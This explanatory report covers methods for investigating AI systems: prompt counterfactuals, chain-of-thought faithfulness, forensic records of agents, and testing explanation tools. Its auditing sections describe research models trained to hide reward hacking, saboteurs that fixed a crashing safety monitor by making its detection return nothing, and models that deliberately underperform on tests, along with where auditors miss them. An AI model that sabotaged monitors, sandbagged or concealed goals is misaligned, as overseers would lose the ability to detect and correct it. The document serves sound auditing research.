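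Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only when the classifier predicted a disagreement. This method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. A failure counted as confirmed if it also occurred in the detailed simulator. The study did not test whether any of the failures would happen on a road, and two simulators can have the same error.

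Physical tests are the most direct way to find out whether a simulated failure also happens in the real world. Katz and colleagues consider flight tests essential for collision-avoidance systems because simulations may not capture the full complexity of real operations. For a car, an investigator might repeat the simulated failure on a closed track with a soft dummy in place of a pedestrian.

If a physical test is impossible, the investigator can compare the robustness value with the simulator's known error. Suppose earlier comparisons show that the simulated speed is always within 1 unit of the real speed. A simulated peak of 120.2 could correspond to a real peak from 119.2 to 121.2, so the counterexample does not prove that the real car would exceed 120. A simulated peak of 125 would prove it, because the real peak would be at least 124. The investigator should measure the error over whole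 runs, because small errors at each step can accumulate as the controller reacts to them.

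## Investigating language models and agents

A language model takes open-ended text, so an investigator can't work through a fixed list of inputs, changing one at a time, as they could with a loan file. The answer can change with the wording of a request, and even between runs of the same request. But language models and agents also provide evidence that other systems rarely do. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and an agent leaves records of the steps it took. Both need checking, because the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the answer and the records are usually incomplete.

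### Changing one thing in a prompt

To test whether something in a prompt caused an answer, an investigator can again use matched pairs that differ only in the suspected cause, but with text the result is easy to misread. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence in each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1%.

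Any edit changes the wording of a text as well as its meaning, so the investigator needs a control that changes only the wording. The size of the edit matters too. When a small Llama model judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, it changed 6% of its answers after a paraphrase that altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% after one that altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match the two edits:

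1. Change the suspected cause in each prompt and note what share of the tokens changed.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing a similar share of the tokens.
3. Send the original and both edited versions to the system, several times each if the answers vary.
4. Compare how far the answers move after each kind of edit, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

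Repeating the unchanged prompt is not a sufficient control. In a reanalysis of a published study of medical advice, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the models' ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when the researchers compared them with the effects of paraphrasing. Gender had no detectable effect, but the reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions and could have missed a small one.

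The method does detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the small Llama model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. In another test, Qwen models guessed from a biography whether its subject was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. Few biographies had probabilities that close to 50%, so the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger Qwen model's answers than paraphrasing did. An investigator who only counted changed answers might dismiss this bias as negligible. Measuring it properly requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

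Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the test too strict. A non-significant result therefore shows only that the effect was hard to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

### Comparing decisions with stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions the things that change a model's decisions. They had seven models approve loans, choose job candidates to interview and admit university applicants.

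1. A separate language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of every case, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The tested model decides both versions. As with matched loan files, the researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed, separately for each direction.
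4. For those pairs, another language model checks whether the tested model cited the attribute as a reason. If it did so in more than 30% of them, the researchers treat the effect as disclosed.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for those from the majority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

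The undisclosed effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. All 22 gender effects that the researchers tallied favoured women, and all 21 race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Many of these 43 effects are the same bias signalled in different ways, such as by a first name or a pronoun, so they are not all separate discoveries. The evidence for some is also weak, because the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported effects.

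Counting changes in each direction separately addresses much of the problem that Yang and colleagues describe, since general sensitivity to wording should push decisions both ways. It does not rule out a side effect that always pushes decisions the same way. For instance, an added sentence about religion might make an application look more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to discard attributes whose edits also changed something else, which removed 42% of the candidates. They acknowledge that some flawed edits may have passed.

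The check for disclosure also has a weakness, because it counts a model's dismissal of an attribute as disclosure. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but in loan decisions Grok sometimes described details of applicants' backgrounds as irrelevant. If a model calls an applicant's ethnicity irrelevant and then decides differently because of it, the stated reason is false, but the method would not report the bias.

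### How often models mention a planted hint

Researchers can also add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 such cases. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

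Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods often disagreed.

| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
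| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to classify whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A percentage like this means little without the definition of acknowledgement used. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

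The design may also exaggerate how often models leave out the real cause. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence for their reasoning to acknowledge.

A model's reasoning can mention an influence that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply would naturally leave out the reasons. Under either explanation, an investigator who sees only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

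An investigator can also ask a model for a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change to the input that would change its answer, and then test the explanation by making that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to ten open-weight models and counts an explanation as faithful only if the suggested edit reverses the model's prediction. Omissions are harder to test. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), fine-tuned models struggled to state influential factors even when they had correctly identified them. A factor's absence from an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the factor had no effect.

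### Searching for behaviour that nobody suspects

All these tests need a suspected cause, even if another model proposes it. But an auditor may have to find out whether a model has a harmful tendency without knowing what that tendency might be. Researchers study this problem by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks's group trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a model is scored during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

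The experiment also supplied techniques that later investigators have reused. One is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another is to give it plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Training a model to conceal a behaviour tends to focus on its replies as an assistant, so other kinds of text may reveal more.

People cannot repeat such an experiment once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one of these, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models.

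AuditBench extends this to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained each into four models. Two learned from example conversations and two from documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, one model then received weaker training against confessing and the other stronger training. In each attempt, an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

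| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

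The three most successful tools need no access to the model's internals, but they need more control than an ordinary chat window allows. Without the helper model, they were no better than conversation alone. One reason is that the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the attempts where it could use plain-text continuation, it never did.

Tools that read or alter the model's internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they reduced the success rate by nearly four percentage points. The scoring was also more lenient than a real inquiry would be, because an investigator could make ten accusations and succeed if one was correct.

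### What conversation reveals and misses

Talking to a model works best for finding behaviour that appears in ordinary replies, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to build an emotional bond. It works much less well for behaviour that appears only with a particular subject, a particular kind of user or a long exchange.

| Hidden behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with another tool |
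|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 with Petri's summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries |
| Expresses scepticism about specific AI regulations (one model) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 with assisted plain-text continuation, 8 of 16 with an internal tool |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers (one model) | Rarely | 15 of 16 with assisted writing of the user's next message |

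The internal tool in the third row was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. It found features related to AI governance, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. No internal tool helped uncover the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated staff of different companies.

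Investigators can have good evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model faked solutions to impossible coding problems. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming contests in that model, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model faked solutions.

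*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. The more often a model expressed its bias, the more often an investigator without internal access identified it, with a correlation of 0.79. Bias about race was the easiest to identify, and bias about age was the hardest.

An investigator may fail to find a behaviour because the model does not show it clearly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using an ordinary Qwen3-14B as the control. Only seven passed the screen, which required a model to show its documented behaviour in more than half its responses to suitable prompts, and far more often than the control.

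Automated investigators can also find evidence and then lose it when they summarize their results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. In one, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor and did so by making its detection functions return nothing. The auditor usually flagged such conversations individually, but its overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores similar to those of the harmless versions, which also misbehaved at times. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

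None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide their sabotage, so this was a fairly easy test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a harder one from 2025, in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on ability tests. Such a model's wrong answers look much like ordinary mistakes.

### The records an agent leaves

An investigator can examine an agent's records as well as its replies. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails, control a web browser and run commands on its owner's computer. The researchers installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and compared copies of the disk made before and after each action. They sorted the agent's records into five groups.

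| Group | What it covers | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent reached a decision | Reasoning text, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings, permissions, personality files |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | Daily notes, long-term memory, user profile |
| Communication | Who contacted it and what each side could see | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
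| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks |

The session transcript is the richest source, containing messages, reasoning and tool calls. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result, so an investigator can match calls to results without relying on timestamps. The separate program logs use the same identifiers. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have altered the transcript.

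OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts, so restarting it after an incident can destroy evidence. Deleted conversations last longer because OpenClaw renames the transcript file instead of erasing it.

Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their groups with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. That study recovered no reasoning text and no structured records of actions, partly because the software no longer logged its activity and partly because the researchers had not looked for reasoning text.

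### Separating a faulty model from a bad document

An agent may act harmfully because of its model, its instructions or something it has read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators who have deployment records to line up the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and then replay the inputs on whatever parts of the system they can reach. For the financial assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product, part of the combined timeline might look like this:

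| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Messages | A client asks where to put €20,000 safely |
| 09:14:05 | Tool call 81 | Search the document store for low-risk products |
| 09:14:06 | Result 81 | A memo recommending the fraudulent product |
| 09:14:11 | Reasoning | Cites the memo |
| 09:14:12 | Tool call 82 | Buy the product |
| 09:14:13 | Result 82 | Purchase complete |

The assistant retrieved the memo before the purchase, so the memo could have caused it. The order alone does not prove that it did, and neither does the mention of the memo in the assistant's reasoning, since stated reasons can be wrong. To test whether the memo was the cause, the investigator has to replay the request with and without it, using a dummy transaction tool so that no money moves. In the run without the memo, an ordinary memo of similar length should replace it, for the same reason that Yang and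 colleagues use paraphrases. If possible, the investigator should also repeat both runs with a version of the model that is known to be sound.

Suppose 100 replays of each combination produce these numbers of purchases:

| | Suspect memo | Ordinary memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployed model** | 40 | 2 |
| **Trusted model** | 3 | 1 |

The suspect memo raises the deployed model's purchase rate by 38 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It has almost no effect on the trusted model, so the purchases depend on both the memo and something specific to the deployed model, such as poisoned training data. If the memo had affected both models equally, the memo itself would be the better explanation. If the deployed model had bought the product equally often with either memo, the investigator would look next at the model, its standing instructions and its memory.

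In the original example, the firm found that the suspect document did not reproduce the behaviour by itself. That result would not rule out the document as a cause if the firm had tested it on a different model, or without the client history that the assistant had at the time.

Investigators reading a timeline can also misidentify who gave an instruction. OpenClaw can create helper agents, and a helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as user messages. Scheduled tasks can also run without a recent message. Gruber and Hilgert therefore trace each action back to its origin and put it in one of four categories: the user directly requested it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it independently, or the evidence is insufficient.

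### What the records cannot settle

Even a full set of OpenClaw's files does not contain everything the model received. The software does not permanently store the assembled context, and its memory files may have changed since the incident. An investigator can recover some earlier versions from the transcript, which records what the agent read and wrote, but the transcript does not record changes the owner made directly. The reasoning text is also incomplete, because providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full reasoning.

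Gruber and Hilgert describe randomness as a more basic limit. They could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even when they fixed every setting they could control. They attribute this to the model's random choice of words, small differences in the context that the software assembles, and outside services whose responses change over time. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check regularly. An investigator who looked only for a scheduled task might wrongly conclude that nobody had requested a reminder.

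Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layout were the same in every run of the agent, but its reasoning, choice of tools and notes differed. Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, so the exact files may not match those in a later case. They did not examine the program's memory or network traffic.

Replaying an incident many times can show how often a document or instruction leads to a harmful action, but not which random choices the model made in the original incident. If an assistant that read a memo and bought a product does so again in 40 of 100 replays with the memo, but buys it in only 2 of 100 without it, the memo very probably contributed to the original purchase. Even complete records cannot rule out the small chance that the assistant would have bought the product anyway.

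## Checking that an investigation tool works

Replaying a request without a suspect memo gives direct evidence of whether the memo mattered. Attribution methods and automated auditors give interpretations, which can be convincing but wrong. Suppose a lender's model relies on the applicant's postcode, but a tool attributes a refusal to income and debt. Most loan officers would believe that explanation, because lenders are supposed to consider income and debt. Plausibility is a poor test of an explanation because a faulty system may not decide the way a sensible one would.

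Some published tests of explanation tools have the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe ERASER, a benchmark that scores explanations of text classifiers by whether they pick out the words people marked as evidence. A tool could score badly on it for correctly identifying words that the model used but people hadn't marked. A better test uses planted ground truth, a behaviour or dependence that researchers build into a system so that they know the right answer.

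### A test with known answers

To find out whether a tool can detect reliance on postcodes, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Train some models with the fault and some without it, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The faulty ones might learn from records in which one postcode almost always led to refusal.
2. Change the postcode in a sample of files to confirm that it affects the decisions of the faulty models and not those of the sound ones.
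3. Give all the models to an investigator who doesn't know which are faulty or what the fault is. Agree beforehand on what counts as a flag.
4. Count the hits (faulty models the investigator flags) and the false alarms (sound models the investigator flags).
5. Repeat the test on another kind of system, and with the fault planted in another way.

The second step is necessary because a model may not learn the planted shortcut, and a tool that then finds nothing is correct. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted visual marks in training images and then added each mark to images that lacked it. They called a model faulty if adding the mark switched its answer to the class associated with that mark more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

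A model with a planted shortcut may not use it on every input. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts in classifiers that use both images and text. It therefore tests tools only on inputs where the classifier followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the fault by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in each class. It then checks whether a tool assigns less importance to the real contents of the images as the models rely more on the block.

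### What a flag is worth

Suppose a tool flags 18 of 20 faulty systems and 9 of 20 sound ones. In the test, 18 of its 27 flags are correct, or 67%. But half the systems in the test were faulty, and the proportion in the field may be much lower. If one system in ten has the fault, the expected results for 1,000 systems are:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 405 | 495 |
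| **Not flagged** | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 495 flags are correct, or about 18%. In general, if h is the hit rate, a the false-alarm rate and b the share of systems with the fault, the share of flags that are correct is

hb / (hb + a(1 − b))

A flag still raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 18%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2%. So an investigator could use the tool to decide which systems to examine first, but not as evidence that a particular system is faulty.

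Forty systems are also too few to measure the error rates precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 97% for the hit rate and 26% to 66% for the false-alarm rate. At the worst ends of both intervals, 11% of flags would be correct, and at the best ends, 29% would be.

If a tool catches 90% of faulty systems, most of its flags would be correct only if its false-alarm rate were below 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the tool would have to examine at least 29 sound systems and flag none of them. Testing a tool on many faulty systems but only a few sound ones therefore leaves its usefulness in practice uncertain.

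### Early tests with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts for the models to learn. They first tested four attribution methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's prediction. All four need access to the model's internals, so the results do not directly apply to LIME or KernelSHAP, which don't need that access.

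The researchers compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlighted only the shortcut, on a scale where 1 means identical. In hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for faulty models that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound models that did not use it. On dog photographs, the simplest method matched the ideal explanation more closely for the sound models (0.76) than for the faulty ones (0.71). A tag is visually striking, and the methods tended to highlight it whether or not the model used it. They did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

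TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, did better. It detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only if the investigator already suspected them. It missed the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the earlier paper's pessimistic conclusion. It proposed a score that works for every type of explanation and argued that some types may reveal a shortcut the user does not know about. But a method can produce different explanations for faulty and sound models and still be of little use to an investigator, who usually has nothing to compare the suspect model with.

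### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

A planted shortcut shows that a model uses an input, but usually not exactly how much. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested tools' scores on small neural networks they had built by hand to follow known formulas. The table gives the mean squared error, where zero is perfect, for three tools that need only a model's outputs.

| What the network calculates | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
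|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A sum in which some inputs cancel others | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| A sum in which some inputs change the weights of others | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Whether all conditions hold | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

All three tools were accurate on the simple sum and worse when inputs interacted. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gaps between them probably come from how they approximate those values. Other errors are harder to interpret. The benchmark calculates its correct answers by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. As the loan example showed, there are several defensible ways to divide credit between inputs that matter only in combination, so a tool can lose points for using a slightly different definition of credit from the benchmark's.

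The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular software library. On one network, the library's version of a tool called DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 when it should have had none. The library normalised the scores at the wrong stage, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. Without a known answer, a user might have had no reason to doubt the original scores.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured how much of each tool's attribution fell on that word. The simplest method, which removes one word at a time and records the effect, put all of its attribution there. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37% and KernelSHAP 14%. The test favoured the simplest method because one word determined the response. With a second model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no tool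 put more than 8% on the trigger word, though this may be due more to the model than to the tools.

### Comparing a tool with plain questioning

A tool can seem to work because the answer was easy to find without it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. A typical model received ten facts about a car and used one to four of them to decide whether to buy it. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest learned no explanation.

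An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and tried to predict others, either with no further help or with the output of one tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra help | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
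| RelP, which traces influence through the model's internals | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| No language model, only a search for simple rules that fit the ten decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When models explained their rules truthfully, asking them worked best. When their explanations were false, RelP helped by four or five points, and the sparse autoencoder made no difference. The simple search in the last row used only these models' decisions and did nearly as well as RelP, but it relied on prior knowledge of the form the rules took. An investigator with similar background knowledge might gain little from access to the models' internals.

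The investigator was clearly better at identifying which facts mattered when it used RelP. When models gave no explanation, it scored 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% without it, on a scale that accounts for both missed and wrongly named facts. Its predictions improved less, because it also had to work out the exact cut-offs.

### When tools disagree

Two tools can disagree even when both work correctly. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements between comparable explanations to how the methods fill in missing inputs and how they treat interactions. Correct tools can differ in either respect, as LIME and Shapley values did for the approved loan applicant. Investigators can examine a disagreement by aligning these choices and running the tools again. If the tools are then meant to calculate the same quantity and still disagree, at least one is inaccurate.

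Agreement between two tools is weak evidence that either is right, since both can make the same mistake. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both normally query a model with unrealistic combinations of inputs. If the model behaves oddly on those, both explanations may be misleading in the same way.

Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. The two models' three most important inputs, according to SHAP, differed in 76.8% of pairs and had none in common in 8.0%. With US census data, sex could be among the top three for one model but not for the other. Each explanation may be accurate for its own model, so an investigator cannot explain a lender's decision by analysing a different model that makes the same decision.

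### When the same tool gives different answers

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refused a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main factors. A second run on the same model and the same applicant's file listed savings, the checking account and credit history. Each run compared the applicant with a different random sample of 100 people.

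This example is more extreme than most. For the same type of model on that dataset, the input with the highest average importance ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On a larger credit dataset, the corresponding input ranked first in only 70% of runs, and 43% of pairs of runs had different leading inputs. Explanations could vary between runs even when the predictions were confident. A customer who asked twice for the main reason for a refusal could get two different answers.

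An investigator can make the output repeatable by fixing the random sample, but this only hides the variation. Hwang and colleagues also tried using a few representative cases instead of a random sample. The explanations became much more consistent, but the top three inputs often differed from those calculated with all the training data. For a decision tree, 89% of these differences exceeded the researchers' threshold for a large difference, compared with 6% for random samples. This is partly because using representative cases changes the comparison group and therefore the question, but it also means that a stable explanation may not be the one the investigator wanted.

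Random variation in a tool's scores also helps show whether a change in those scores is meaningful. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested how SHAP and LIME scores changed when a model that predicted income received each person's age rounded to the middle of an age band. Patel first ran both tools repeatedly without changing anything, to measure how much their scores varied by chance. Rounding changed SHAP's score for age by 2.4 to 59 times its chance variation, depending on the bands. LIME's score also changed for all six sets of bands, but the typical change exceeded its chance variation for only two of them, so all six changes might have looked meaningful without the repeated runs.

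LIME's own measure of quality, the fit of its linear formula, stayed at about 0.54 throughout and so did not reveal any of this. SHAP's scores always added up correctly, but the method guarantees that, so it is no evidence of stability.

The two studies also show that an explanation's scores can be stable when its ranking of inputs is not, and vice versa. In Patel's test, the scores changed but the three most important inputs usually stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found small changes in the scores but large changes in the rankings, possibly because several inputs had similar scores. An investigator should check that the ranking is stable before naming the main reason for a decision, and that the scores are stable before stating how much an input mattered. In either case, reporting the results of several runs is better than choosing one.

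### Whether tools help people find faults

An accurate tool may still not help its user. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three types of explanation. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts.

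People who had no warning gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw any type of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Explanations were therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for discovering a fault.

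Later evidence is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI decisions, whether or not the decisions were right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance. Its own experiment varies how correct the explanations are and tests whether people can predict what the model will do. Predicting the model's behavior is closer to an investigator's task than judging whether an explanation is helpful.

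AI investigators can misuse tools too. In the tests of hidden behaviours in language models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that adjusting a model's activations to encourage honesty often made it claim faults it did not have. The investigator then followed these false leads. When the investigator had summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. A test should therefore include the person or program that will use the tool, not just the tool's output.

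Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in all 56 of their models, so the published success rates are hit rates and do not measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. The base-rate calculation above also requires results from models with nothing planted in them. Even those models could have faults, because the researchers did not remove odd behaviours that the original model already had.

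### What can serve as the right answer

The best available ground truth depends on the kind of system.

| System | Source of the right answer | What it can check | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A known formula | Which inputs matter, which do not and, with an agreed way of dividing credit, by how much | Whether the tool works on large models that learned from real data |
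| Recommender | Real users' feeds, or a null model | Whether test accounts see what people see, or whether a simple cause could explain a pattern | Why the platform made its choices |
| Controller | A violation that others can replay | Whether a reported failure is real in the simulator | Failures the tool missed, and what caused the ones it found |
| Language model | A behaviour that researchers trained in | Whether an investigator can find a hidden behaviour | Whether natural faults are as easy to find |

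A known formula is the strongest of these because it also shows which inputs don't affect the model's output, so testers can count false alarms as well as hits. A replayable violation comes from the system under investigation, so testers don't have to plant a defect, and the organisers of the falsification competition could check each one by calculation. But replayable violations don't show what every tool missed. Testers can partly fix this by building a controller with a known defect and counting how often each tool finds it.

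Recommenders have the weakest ground truth. A null model, such as those in the TikTok election audit, only rules out the explanations it includes. Real feeds show what people received, but not what the platform would have recommended to somebody else. To test an audit method properly, researchers could build a small recommender, add a known political bias to some copies and run the audit blind on all of them. This would show whether the method can detect the bias and how often it reports bias where there is none, though a small recommender may respond to users very differently from TikTok's.

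### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A tool that finds planted faults may be detecting traces left by the training that planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If only the quirk affected detection, a tool should have done equally well on all models with the same quirk.

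The researchers tested four tools that read or alter a model's internals, and most gave very different results depending on how a model had acquired its quirk. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it helped identify the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, 16.3% in new models that learned the quirk by imitating those models' outputs, and 10.8% in models whose developers had worked the quirk into the original model's normal training data. The last method is probably closer to how natural faults arise. No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest for every quirk and tool.

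The success of methods that do not use a model's internals also depends on how the model was trained. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an investigator that continued plain text with the help of another model found the hidden behaviour in 87% of attempts on one group of models. Those models had learned from documents, so the method matched their training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

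Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had become worse at general conversation and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Retraining them by a gentler method largely repaired this. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate values into words, improved most on the models that had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of its poor results in Pando.

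The paper recommends comparing each test model with the original model on general knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations before using it to judge a tool. If the test model's abilities are too damaged, testers can average the two models' weights, which restores some of those abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. These steps make a test model more realistic in general, but they do not establish that its planted fault resembles a natural one.

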